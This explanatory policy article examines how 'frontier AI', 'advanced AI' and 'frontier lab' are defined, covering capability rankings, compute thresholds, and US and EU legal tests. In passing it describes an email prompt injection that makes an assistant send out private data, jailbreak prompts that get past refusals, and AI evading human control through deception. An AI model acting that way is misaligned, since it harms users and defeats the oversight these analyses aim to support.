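# How "Advanced AI", "Frontier AI" and "Frontier Lab" Are Defined

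## What the three terms mean and where they came from

Researchers, companies and governments use "advanced AI", "frontier AI" and "frontier lab" to refer to the most capable artificial intelligence and the firms that build it. Advanced AI is the loosest term and covers almost anything much more capable than ordinary software, including systems that nobody has built yet. Frontier AI is narrower, and as a policy term it dates from the summer of 2023. People use it to mean either the most capable general-purpose AI of its time or AI capable enough to pose severe risks to the public, and they do not always distinguish the two. A frontier lab is a company that builds frontier AI. The terms began as shorthand in policy papers, but California and New York have since passed laws about frontier models, so companies now have to know whether their latest models count as frontier models.

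### How developers make a model and measure the work

Nearly every system in this debate is built on a foundation model, a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are the familiar example. A foundation model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, stored as a number called a weight or parameter, and training sets these numbers.

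A language model's training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in a stretch of text. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly, and the process repeats over billions or trillions of examples. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI risks that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the next stage, post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers.

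Running the finished model is called inference, and it happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question. Inference has become more demanding, because "reasoning" systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes far more computation. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from this extra computation and from post-training, whereas earlier improvements came largely from bigger pre-training runs.

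A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and a model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) compares this total to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. People often confuse training compute with the speed of a chip, which engineers measure in FLOP per second, or with the machines themselves, which are often called "compute" too. The glossary of UK Parliament POST, the office that briefs British legislators on science and technology, defines compute as computing systems assembled at scale.

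The legal thresholds are 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York. A strong data-centre processor of the early 2020s was rated at roughly a thousand trillion operations a second. Running continuously at that speed, one chip would need about 320 years to perform 10^25 operations and about 3,200 years to perform 10^26. Twenty thousand of these chips could perform 10^26 operations in about two months if they ran at full speed the whole time, which in practice they do not.

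Once a developer has the weights, it can keep them on its own servers and sell access, or publish them. A model whose weights anyone can download and run is an open-weight model. (Writers in 2023 often called this "open-source", a term software engineers use more strictly.) A model's abilities can also be passed on without its weights through distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues describe cases in which about 1,000 examples from a leading model were enough to fine-tune a highly capable one. The student cannot get ahead of the state of the art this way, but it can follow closely at a small fraction of the cost.

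The last of the basic terms is dual use, which means fit for both harmless and harmful purposes, or for both civilian and military ones. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites a case in which researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The ability to find flaws in software is also dual use, since the person who finds a flaw may want to repair it or use it to break in.

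### Four published definitions of frontier AI

Glossaries can show what a term has come to mean outside the group that coined it. Besides the British parliamentary glossary and the Third Way memo, two others are useful here. The Scottish Sensory Centre's *BSL AI Glossary*, from the University of Edinburgh, explains AI vocabulary for users of British Sign Language. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) comes from a writing group from Chinese research institutions, with contributors from many countries.

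| Source | What frontier AI is | What it takes in | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Parliament POST | General-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones | A few large language models; the examples are ChatGPT, Claude and Bard | Specialised models; any test of danger; any compute figure |
| Scottish Sensory Centre | The most advanced and capable systems at a given time | Whole systems, with broad abilities or very large training data as typical signs | Any test of danger; any compute figure |
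| Sexton | Current models that represent the state of the art | Seven named models from seven companies, as of May 2026 | Agent products built on top of models, such as OpenAI Codex |
| World Internet Conference | Models at the frontier of capability, in general or specialised domains | Agents, groups of agents and robots built on such models | Any fixed threshold for parameters or training compute |

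All four define the frontier by rank in capability. Most also mention risk, but as something that tends to follow from great capability, so showing that a model is safe would not exclude it from any of these definitions. They differ on what kinds of things can be at the frontier. Sexton says that Codex and similar products are agentic systems and therefore not frontier models, and he warns that rules written for models will miss them. The World Internet Conference counts an agent built on a frontier model as frontier AI. Two documents can therefore classify the same product differently even when they describe its capabilities the same way.

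Models and systems are easy to confuse. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. The British POST glossary gives ChatGPT as an example of a frontier *model*, a mistake that is harmless in a glossary but could do a lot of harm in a statute. Its list of examples is also dated. Google has since retired the name Bard, and Sexton's later memo lists seven examples instead of three. The glossary does open with a caution that definitions in this area are not universally agreed and change fast.

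Some writers include both relative capability and danger in one definition. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a cutting-edge, state-of-the-art or highly capable model, and adds that such models "also may possess hazardous or dual-use capabilities" severe enough to threaten public safety. Because of the word "may", a harmless state-of-the-art model still qualifies on a strict reading, and the alternative "or highly capable" includes models some way behind the leaders.

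### "Advanced AI" is wider and vaguer

The parliamentary glossary has entries for frontier AI, general-purpose AI and artificial general intelligence, but not for advanced AI. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), makes the fullest attempt to define the term. It collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for powerful AI and uses "advanced AI" as the umbrella term for all of them, covering systems that are sophisticated, highly capable, likely to transform society, or some mixture of these.

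The review also lists "advanced AI" as a separate term, with two conflicting definitions. The first covers systems that are highly capable and general-purpose, which describes many products on sale today. The second covers systems substantially more capable and more dangerous than existing ones. Taken literally, the second definition can never apply to a system that exists, because each new release raises the threshold.

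Specialists use "advanced AI" for both future and existing systems. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 guide for people who talk to policymakers about extreme risks, quotes several practitioners. One reserves the term for systems significantly more sophisticated than today's, while another uses it as a synonym for "frontier AI", meaning systems already more advanced than nearly all others of their time. The guide describes the term favourably, as neutral and free of jargon, but says that writers have to specify what counts as advanced.

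Three related terms are general-purpose AI, transformative AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). General-purpose AI can perform, or be adapted to, a wide range of tasks, regardless of how well it performs them. Transformative AI is defined by its consequences, usually a change in society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. AGI commonly means AI that equals or surpasses people across most cognitive tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns against confusing AGI with general-purpose AI, of which many examples already exist.

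Frontier AI is usually defined as a subset of general-purpose AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that generality concerns the range of tasks a model can do, while the frontier concerns how capable it is compared with its contemporaries, so a general-purpose model can be far from the frontier. California's law likewise defines a frontier model as a foundation model that meets an extra condition on training compute. The World Internet Conference is the exception, because its definition also includes specialised models.

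### How "frontier AI" entered policy in 2023

"Frontier" is an old metaphor in technology, and AI researchers used it before it became a policy term. In 2023, a group led by Toby Shevlane at Google DeepMind wrote about testing models "at the frontier" for extreme risks. Later that year, "Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety", by Anderljung and 23 colleagues, made it a policy term. The paper, which OpenAI posted on 6 July, introduces "frontier AI" as its own label for highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It proposes safety standards, registration with regulators and possibly licences for the developers.

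The obvious name was "general-purpose AI", but the drafters of the EU AI Act were already using it for a much wider class. The paper says in a footnote that it avoids the phrase to prevent confusion. It also concedes that its definition, which was meant to start a discussion, is too imprecise for a regulation.

The term spread within weeks. Later in July the White House published voluntary safety commitments by leading AI companies, which also referred to frontier models. The same month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Staff of three of those four companies had co-written the July paper, in their own names and without committing their employers. That overlap probably helps explain why the industry adopted the word so quickly. It probably also helps explain the suspicion, recorded in the 2023 guide, that anyone who uses the word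 is sympathetic to the industry.

Anderljung and colleagues defined "frontier" by danger, but as the term spread, the Forum and the British government adopted a usage based on how a model compares with the best existing ones. The guide noted at the time that a future model that is powerful by 2023 standards but ordinary when released could meet the July definition without being "frontier" in the everyday sense.

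In November 2023 the British government hosted other governments at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit, whose declared subject was frontier AI. The resulting Bletchley Declaration stated that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". This gave the word "frontier" a diplomatic standing that no company or think tank could have given it.

The summit was about frontier AI, but it did not settle the vocabulary. It led to the international scientific report on AI risks, whose original title referred to the "Safety of Advanced AI". The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *International AI safety report 2025* (2025), introduces it to the public as a report about general-purpose AI. Despite the different terms, most people seem to have understood which models were meant.

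### From frontier model to frontier lab

"Frontier lab" has no founding paper. It seems to have grown out of "frontier model", as a name for whoever makes such models. In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues wrote of "frontier AI developers". LawAI's review and Sexton's 2026 memo both use "frontier AI labs" in passing, and the memo does not explain the phrase. "Lab" is used loosely, since these organisations are mostly large companies with products and customers.

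An older term was "AGI lab", which a group led by Jonas Schuett defined in 2023 as an organisation with the stated goal of building AGI, naming OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. "Frontier lab" depends on what a company has built rather than what it says it wants. An outsider can check this more easily, and the term also covers companies that make very capable models without talking about AGI.

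Any uncertainty about which models are frontier models therefore makes it uncertain which companies are frontier labs. If the British glossary has the right examples, there were three frontier labs when it was written. Sexton's list implies seven, adding Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Some of the difference is due to the passage of time, but some depends on how far a model can fall behind the leader and still count as state of the art, and neither source gives a cutoff. Legislators have preferred the term "frontier developer", which they can tie to a definition.

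### Why the choice of word matters

Advice on terminology in 2023 was largely about how audiences would react to each term. The guide for policy communicators recommends "frontier AI" to writers who mean only the few leading models of the moment, and warns them that models behind the frontier can also be dangerous and are available to more people. It notes that "frontier" is well received in Washington, where it recalls Kennedy's New Frontier and the proposed Endless Frontier Act, although one person consulted associated it with colonial expansion. "AGI" sounds like science fiction to many people and like marketing to some, and "transformative AI" is jargon. "Highly capable foundation model" was a serious alternative, partly because European legislators already knew the term "foundation model".

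A reader's comment under the guide quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, regretting that the company had committed so heavily to the older term "AGI". He complained that the term stresses generality above everything else. GPT-3 was general, but he and his colleagues were not comfortable calling it AGI.

The choice matters more in law, where a definition determines whom the law binds and what the regulator may do. LawAI adds that courts in many countries give an undefined term its ordinary meaning, so a judge might take "advanced AI" or "frontier AI" to cover something quite different from what specialists meant. A definition is also usually a proxy for what worries legislators, and people can exploit the gap between the two. LawAI's example is the Outer Space Treaty of the late 1960s, which forbade placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union developed a weapon that completed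 only part of an orbit, so it could threaten the same targets without technically breaking the rule.

The review also takes its criteria for judging a legal definition from Schuett. A definition should not cover too much or too little, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Others have added that a developer should be able to tell in advance, ideally before building a model, whether the rules will apply to it. These criteria conflict. "The most capable models of the day" is flexible and easy to understand, but a developer cannot know at the start of training how capable rival models will be at the end. A threshold based on the number of operations used in training is precise and known early, but it indicates rather little about what the model can do.

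People who have tried to write these terms into rules have used four tests, often in combination. A test of rank compares a model with the best existing models. A test of danger checks for particular capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, regardless of what rival models can do. A compute threshold applies the rule to models trained with more than a set number of operations. A test of developer size measures the company, usually by revenue, and reserves the heaviest duties for the largest firms.

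## Definitions that compare a model with the best existing ones

Anyone applying a relative definition has to decide which models to compare against, how to measure capability, and how close to the best a model must be. The best-known definitions specify only the comparison models.

### "Exceed" and "match or exceed"

The four companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum wrote the strictest definition. Their joint announcement of July 2023, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, defined frontier models as large machine-learning models that can do many kinds of task and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". An organisation had to develop and deploy such models to join the forum.

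Read literally, the Forum's definition excludes almost every model. A model that beats all its rivals qualifies when it is released, but it then becomes one of the most advanced existing models, and it cannot exceed itself. A model that is a close second at release never qualifies. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes a ranking that OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year, until February 2024. By that ranking, at most one of the four founders had a model ahead of everyone else's when the Forum began. The founders presumably had the next generation of models in mind and did not mean to exclude themselves.

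The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, uses a looser test. It defines frontier AI as very capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The word "match" allows the leading model and any equal rivals to qualify at the same time. But two models almost never get the same score on every test, so in practice "match" has to mean "come close to", and the paper doesn't specify how close. A reader who allows a wide margin will count many more models as frontier AI than one who allows a narrow margin.

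"Today's" is also ambiguous. If it refers to October 2023, the definition sets a fixed bar at about the level of GPT-4, which many models now exceed. If it refers to the day someone applies the definition, the bar rises whenever a new model surpasses the previous best. The UK government seems to have meant a moving bar. Its companion paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, predicts that open-source models will improve but stay behind the frontier, whereas improving models would eventually pass a fixed bar.

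The discussion paper left out powerful but narrow systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the image generator DALL·E 3. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) partly reversed this. It kept "match or exceed" but added "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". On the most natural reading, a narrow system also has to match the most advanced models, but it is hard to say how to compare a program like AlphaFold with a chatbot.

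Six months later, leading companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments' definition covers "models or systems" and omits "today's", so it is easier to read as setting a threshold that rises as the best models improve.

By September 2024, the Frontier Model Forum had dropped "exceed" and adopted a new definition for membership purposes, published on its *Our mission* page. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months", either on ordinary benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk capabilities. The Forum was still using this definition in September 2026. It says it deliberately made the definition broader than the current state of the art so that more organisations could contribute to its work.

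The twelve-month delay means that a model remains a frontier model until a better one has been in wide use for a year. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, so GPT-4 would have remained a frontier model until about February 2025. The delay also allows several companies to qualify at once, since each only has to beat last year's models.

Because of the words "widely deployed", the twelve months never start for a model that a company keeps in-house or offers only to selected customers. Such a model doesn't raise the threshold for other developers, however capable it is. Sexton reported in May 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting their latest models to chosen companies and organisations because of the models' skill at cyber attack and defence.

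The British government appears to have kept its wording, since the discussion paper it updated in April 2025 still contains the "match or exceed" sentence. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, the government's model-testing body, published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which has a glossary of two dozen terms that doesn't include "frontier AI". The institute simply says that it concentrates on large language models that represent the frontier of capability.

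### Naming examples

Many people probably learn what a frontier model is from a list. A list can be more informative than a verbal definition because it shows how wide a margin the writer had in mind. Sexton's list of 15 May 2026 includes newer models from the three companies behind the British examples of 2023 (ChatGPT, Claude and Bard). These are OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other four entries are Meta's Muse Spark, xAI's Grok 4.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V4.

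How quickly a list goes out of date depends partly on whether it names products or model versions. The British examples are products, and a company can replace the model inside a product and keep the name. "The model underlying ChatGPT" was a fair example of a frontier model in 2023 and still is, although the model has changed. Sexton names particular versions, which is more precise, but five of his seven came out between 8 and 24 April 2026, so a list from the end of March could have shared at most two entries with his. In September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which is well ahead of the OpenAI model on his list. Sexton does warn that the set changes constantly.

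The rule behind a list is also hard to infer, since Sexton gives no cutoff. The research organisation Epoch AI found that every model to lead its capability index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. So neither Mistral, which is French, nor DeepSeek, which is Chinese, has led the index in that time. Their models belong on the list only if the frontier includes models some months behind the leader. That is a reasonable view, but a developer whose model is slightly weaker than Mistral's can't tell from the list whether its model counts as frontier.

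### Measuring the distance

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, makes it possible to state a margin in numbers. Epoch combines results from several dozen benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into one score per model. It assumes that a model's expected result on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability, *C*, and the benchmark's difficulty, *D*:

expected result = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

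Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit the known results. It can therefore compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as results from other models connect the benchmarks.

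Epoch AI set the scale's arbitrary units by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150. GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 125.8, and GPT-6 Astra scores 167 as of September 2026. Epoch estimates that the top score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, but warns that its estimates for the period before 2023 are very uncertain.

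The leading model also changes much more often than it used to. The Decoder, drawing on Epoch's data, counts 17 changes between February 2024 and June 2026, with the median model leading for about seven weeks. After GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for just over three months. If only the leader counted as a frontier model, a regulator would typically have less than two months to deal with a model before it left the category.

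A model qualifies for longer if the definition includes every model within a set margin of the top score. The table applies margins of 5 and 15 points to four models that have held the record, at the times when three of them set it. Many other models led in between.

| When | Leader | Lowest score within 5 points | Lowest score within 15 points | Which of the earlier record-setters remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
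| December 2024 | o1, 142.3 | 137.3 | 127.3 | Neither margin keeps GPT-4 (125.8) |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, 150 | 145 | 135 | The 15-point margin keeps o1; neither keeps GPT-4 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 167 | 162 | 152 | Neither margin keeps GPT-5, o1 or GPT-4 |

GPT-5, the best model in August 2025, no longer qualifies thirteen months later, missing even the 15-point margin's cutoff by two points. GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model on Sexton's list, scores roughly 158, so it qualifies under the 15-point margin but not under the 5-point margin, less than five months after its release. At 15 points a year, the 5-point margin equals about four months of progress and the 15-point margin about a year. With a new leader about every seven weeks, two or three former leaders would qualify under the 5-point margin and about seven under the 15-point margin. These counts are rough because some new leaders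 raise the record by much more than others.

The wide margin of 15 points happens to set nearly the same threshold as the Forum's current definition. In September 2026, the strongest model that had been widely deployed for a full year was probably GPT-5, so a new model had to score above about 150 to qualify under the Forum's definition, compared with 152 under the 15-point rule. The thresholds would differ more if progress sped up or slowed down. Before April 2024, when the top score was rising at about half the later rate, 15 points represented nearly two years of progress. A margin in points fixes the range of ability within the category but lets the time a model stays in it vary, whereas the Forum's twelve-month rule does roughly the opposite.

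The choice of margin also decides whether open-weight models count. Edwards and Emberson, the researchers behind *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, up from three months in an October 2025 estimate. The average gap in score was 8 points. A 5-point margin would therefore usually exclude every open-weight model, and a 15-point margin would let the best ones in. (Eight points at 15 points a year would be more than six months, not four. The mismatch is probably due to the leaders advancing in jumps.)

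### How far to trust a ranking

A numerical cutoff is less exact than it looks. Epoch AI publishes a confidence interval with each score, and a model such as GPT-5.2, which scores about 152, could fall on either side of the 15-point line in September 2026. Epoch also adds benchmarks, and seven new ones were being used in the index by July 2026, according to its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Because Epoch fits all the scores together, new benchmarks can slightly shift the scores of old models, so an unchanged model could in principle enter or leave the category.

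The estimated gap between open models and the leading ones depends on the test. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2025 that open models were four months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages results on well-known benchmarks. On tests from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI can complete, the lag was as much as eight months. The institute suggests that developers of trailing models may tune them more heavily for the popular benchmarks, or that open models may have more trouble with long tasks that they must do alone. If the tuning explanation is right, a legal definition based on popular benchmarks would give developers who want to avoid regulation a reason to aim for mediocre scores.

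Results also depend on the software around the model. A scaffold is a program that lets a model use tools and split a job into steps. The institute found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised average success on a set of software-engineering problems by almost 40 per cent compared with the model alone. New models without a scaffold generally performed worse than the previous generation's best agent. An older model with a good scaffold can therefore outrank a newer model without one. Because the Seoul wording includes systems, the older model and its scaffold might together be at the frontier even though the model alone is not.

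Unreleased models are a harder problem because most outsiders can't test them. The British institute receives some models before release, but only with the developer's cooperation, and its trends report does not name the models it tested. A company knows how good its own unreleased model is but has to guess about everyone else's. No single party can therefore rank all "existing models" if the term includes unreleased ones, but a ranking of only released models may lag well behind what the leading companies are using internally.

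### Why a dangerous model can drop out

The main advantage of a relative test is that it keeps the category small, because older models drop out as better ones appear. Under a fixed threshold, the category grows every year as the technology improves. A regulator with a few dozen specialists could realistically examine a handful of models closely. A relative test also keeps up with the technology without anyone having to amend a threshold, provided somebody keeps the ranking of models up to date.

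Under these definitions, a model can stop counting as frontier when a better one is released, even though it has become no safer. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* gave the example in 2023 of GPT-4, which would presumably stop being a frontier model once a much more powerful GPT-5 came out. In early 2024, models first outperformed biologists with PhDs on the British institute's open-ended biology questions. Under a 15-point margin, those models would have left the category long ago, though their answers are as good as they were then.

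By the institute's figures, open-weight models catch up with leading models within four to eight months, so by the time a leading model drops out of the category under a one-year rule, anyone can probably download something comparable. The institute also says that users can remove the safeguards from open models quickly and cheaply. A dangerous ability may therefore reach the largest number of people just as the models that have it leave the category. People who worry about this generally want a fixed standard of danger in addition to the relative test, or instead of it.

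Toner and Fist considered this choice after a series of workshops in the summer of 2023 organised by their employers, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the Center for a New American Security. They write that "frontier AI" can mean either models at or beyond the current cutting edge or any models above a certain threshold of risk. Like the 2023 guide, they note that the risk-based meaning differs from the everyday sense of "frontier", but they see its appeal because severe risk was the reason for wanting to regulate these models.

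They distinguish a "thin" version of the moving frontier, which includes only models with unprecedented capability or scale, from a "thicker" one, which also includes models somewhat behind those. In these terms, the Forum used a thin frontier in 2023 and a thicker one in 2024, and Sexton's list also uses a thicker one.

Toner and Fist come down on the side of the moving frontier, and their reason depends on what they want the category for. They thought that licences and compulsory safety tests were premature, because nobody had agreed on the tests and government agencies lacked the expertise. What the United States could usefully do at once was find out what companies were building. They suggest a registry in which developers would report a model's training compute, its data and design, its test results and their own safety practices. For that purpose it matters less if old models drop out,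 since the government already has the information about them. The argument would not carry over to a rule requiring safeguards on dangerous models, where dropping out would end the protection. The authors accept that governments need to manage the risks of older and narrower models too, and doubt that a single set of rules can do it all. (Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and staff from OpenAI and Microsoft contributed technical advice to the workshops.)

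They mention that a law could apply broadly and let companies exempt themselves where appropriate. This might help with unreleased models, because the company would have to show that its model was behind the frontier, and only the company can test the model before release.

### Defining the frontier by what nobody yet understands

A law could use unfamiliarity as the test if the point of watching the frontier is that new models may surprise people. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, another paper from LawAI, calls this an "epistemic element". It would separate well-understood models, whose risks are known, from poorly understood ones that may pose unforeseen risks. A model would leave the category once regulators were familiar enough with its capabilities and dangers.

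The paper's precedent is the Toxic Substances Control Act, a US law on chemicals. As the paper describes it, nobody may manufacture a "new chemical substance" without a licence. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies make or have made in the United States, and any substance not on the list counts as new. The rule applies even if the agency has not shown that a new chemical is dangerous.

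This test would often pick out the same models as a relative one, because the most capable models also tend to be the newest. If progress stopped, though, the leading model would stay at the relative frontier indefinitely but would leave the epistemic category as people studied it. A model of middling ability that worked in a novel way would be unfamiliar without ranking near the top. A model that rivals overtook within weeks would stay in the epistemic category until someone had examined it properly, which fixes one of the worst flaws of the relative test.

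It is hard to know when a model has become familiar. LawAI concedes that the idea may be hard to put into practice, and says that a law would probably need either a measurable stand-in for unknown capabilities or a regulator with authority to sort models by a set procedure. Chemicals are easier to classify because a substance has a definite composition, so an official can look it up, and it stays the same after it is listed. The British discussion paper notes that researchers and users often discover abilities that testing before release had missed, and that better prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning can add to a model's abilities at little cost. A regulator might therefore declare a model understood and later find that a new scaffold had made it much better at breaking into computers.

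The chemical list also contains many dangerous substances, which are "known" only in the sense that someone has made them before. US law has separate provisions for restricting them. A definition based on unfamiliarity would need similar provisions for dangerous models that regulators already understand well.

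## Definitions by dangerous capability

Under an absolute test, a model is a frontier model if it could do severe harm, regardless of how it ranks against other models. The best model in the world would not count if it could do nothing dangerous. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would still count after better models had come out. This addresses the main complaint about relative definitions, that models leave the category without becoming safer. The drawback is that someone has to decide which abilities are dangerous enough and then find out which models have them.

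### The definition of July 2023, clause by clause

Most later definitions of this kind resemble the 2023 definition by Anderljung and colleagues, which covers highly capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" posing severe risks to public safety.

The definition sets no level of performance for "highly capable". Under a footnote, a foundation model counts if someone could fine-tune it to pose a severe risk in a single narrow field, so a model that is mediocre at most things could in principle qualify on its ability in chemistry alone. "Foundation model" is the more restrictive term, because it rules out systems built for one job, including dangerous ones.

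"Frontier AI Regulation" defines frontier models as those that "could" have dangerous capabilities, rather than those that do, because many of the precautions it proposes come before anyone knows what a model can do. In mid-2023 the paper considered no deployed foundation model sufficiently dangerous, so a definition that required proven capabilities would have covered no deployed model. But "could" on its own covers almost any large new model, because nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability. An appendix therefore narrows the class to models for which there is good reason to suspect such capabilities. Until someone has tested a model, the paper's provisional criteria are whether it advances the state of the art or was trained with an exceptionally large amount of computation.

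The paper defines "severe risks" as serious physical harm, or disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, whether through misuse or by accident. It gives four examples of capabilities that might be enough to pose such risks: letting a non-expert make new biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carrying out unprecedented cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The appendix gives a more useful criterion, which limits advance regulation to cases where the harm would be so serious that remedies after the event would not be enough. This is a reason to treat a weapon differently from, say, a defamatory chatbot.

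Someone would still have to decide which capabilities count as dangerous. The authors consider letting an expert regulator keep a list but worry that it would grow until it overburdened developers. A legislature could restrain the regulator by naming factors to weigh, such as the scale and probability of "counterfactual harms", which would not have happened without the model. The authors expect estimating these to be extremely difficult and contentious.

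The paper notes that even under an absolute threshold, a model might stop being a frontier model as society's defences improve. If software companies learned to repair flaws faster than attackers could exploit them, a model that is good at finding flaws would pose less risk than it does now. This drop in society's vulnerability would be a better reason to reclassify the model than the release of a stronger rival.

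Some of the authors would have preferred to define frontier development as work aimed at new and broad capabilities, so that a regulator could apply the rules without first judging how dangerous a model was likely to be.

### Three reasons for a separate category

Governments already regulate AI according to how it is used, with special rules for areas such as policing or power grids. Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons why this approach is not enough for frontier models.

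"Frontier AI Regulation" begins with the difficulty of predicting what a model will be able to do. A language model's average error falls smoothly as developers add computation and data, but particular skills can appear quite suddenly. Its examples are modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Other researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are, partly because a pass-or-fail score can make steady improvement look abrupt. The paper's argument doesn't depend on who is right, since people also discover unexpected abilities after a model's release. Users found, for example, that asking a model to reason step by step made it much better at solving problems.

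A deployed model is also hard to secure against misuse. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get round the refusals. Attackers can also hide instructions in ordinary material. In one of the paper's examples, an email contains text that looks innocent to the recipient but causes their AI assistant to send out private data. Blocking everything suspicious would block legitimate uses too, because whether an output is harmful can depend on facts the developer never sees. For example, writing marketing copy and writing propaganda may require the same skill.

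Capabilities also spread beyond a model's developer. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but very little to run, which meant far more people could misuse a model than build one. Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. A Stanford team then spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on outputs from an OpenAI model to try to reproduce ChatGPT. Thieves could also steal a model before its developer released it.

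Rules about use can be enforced against hospitals and banks, but not against a criminal with a downloaded copy of a model, so "Frontier AI Regulation" proposes that duties begin during development. The argument is strong, but the first of the three problems makes the paper's definition hard to apply. If nobody can predict when a dangerous capability will appear, developers can't know before training whether a model will have one, yet the paper says they should know in advance whether the rules will apply.

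### The dual-use foundation model of 2023

President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 made the idea an official category, the "dual-use foundation model". Such a model had to be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), have at least tens of billions of parameters, and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform at a high level, or be easy to modify to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety.

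The order listed three dangers as examples:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

These are three of the four examples given by Anderljung and colleagues. The fourth, disinformation, would have been by far the hardest to regulate in a country with strong protection for speech.

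A model met the order's definition even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous use. If users can remove or evade a safeguard, a regulator needs to know what the model can do without it. The phrase about easy modification has a similar purpose, though the order did not specify how much work counted as easy.

Executive Order 14110's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" was little tested in practice. It triggered reporting duties, but a compute threshold determined which companies had to report until the Commerce Department could write technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

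### High-impact capabilities in the European Union

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those "with systemic risk". Systemic risks include foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely through the products built on a model. These harms were the legislators' reason for regulating, but the Act selects models by how their capabilities rank against those of other models. It ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The British government defines frontier AI in almost the same words.

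A model can enter the category because it has such capabilities, which the law presumes above a set amount of training compute. Or the European Commission can designate it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. For this decision the Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

| What the criterion concerns | Annex XIII criteria |
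|---|---|
| What went into the model | Number of parameters; quality or size of the training data; training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy |
| What the model can do | Types of input and output, with biological sequences as one example; results on benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, ability to learn new tasks and access to tools |
| How far the model reaches | Impact on the EU market, presumed at 10,000 registered business users; number of registered end-users |

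Only the middle row is about capability, and the annex does not require proof that a model can do a particular kind of harm. A widely used model of moderate ability could score well on reach. This makes sense for a law about systemic risk, since a fault in a model that thousands of businesses rely on can do damage even if the model can't provide information about weapons.

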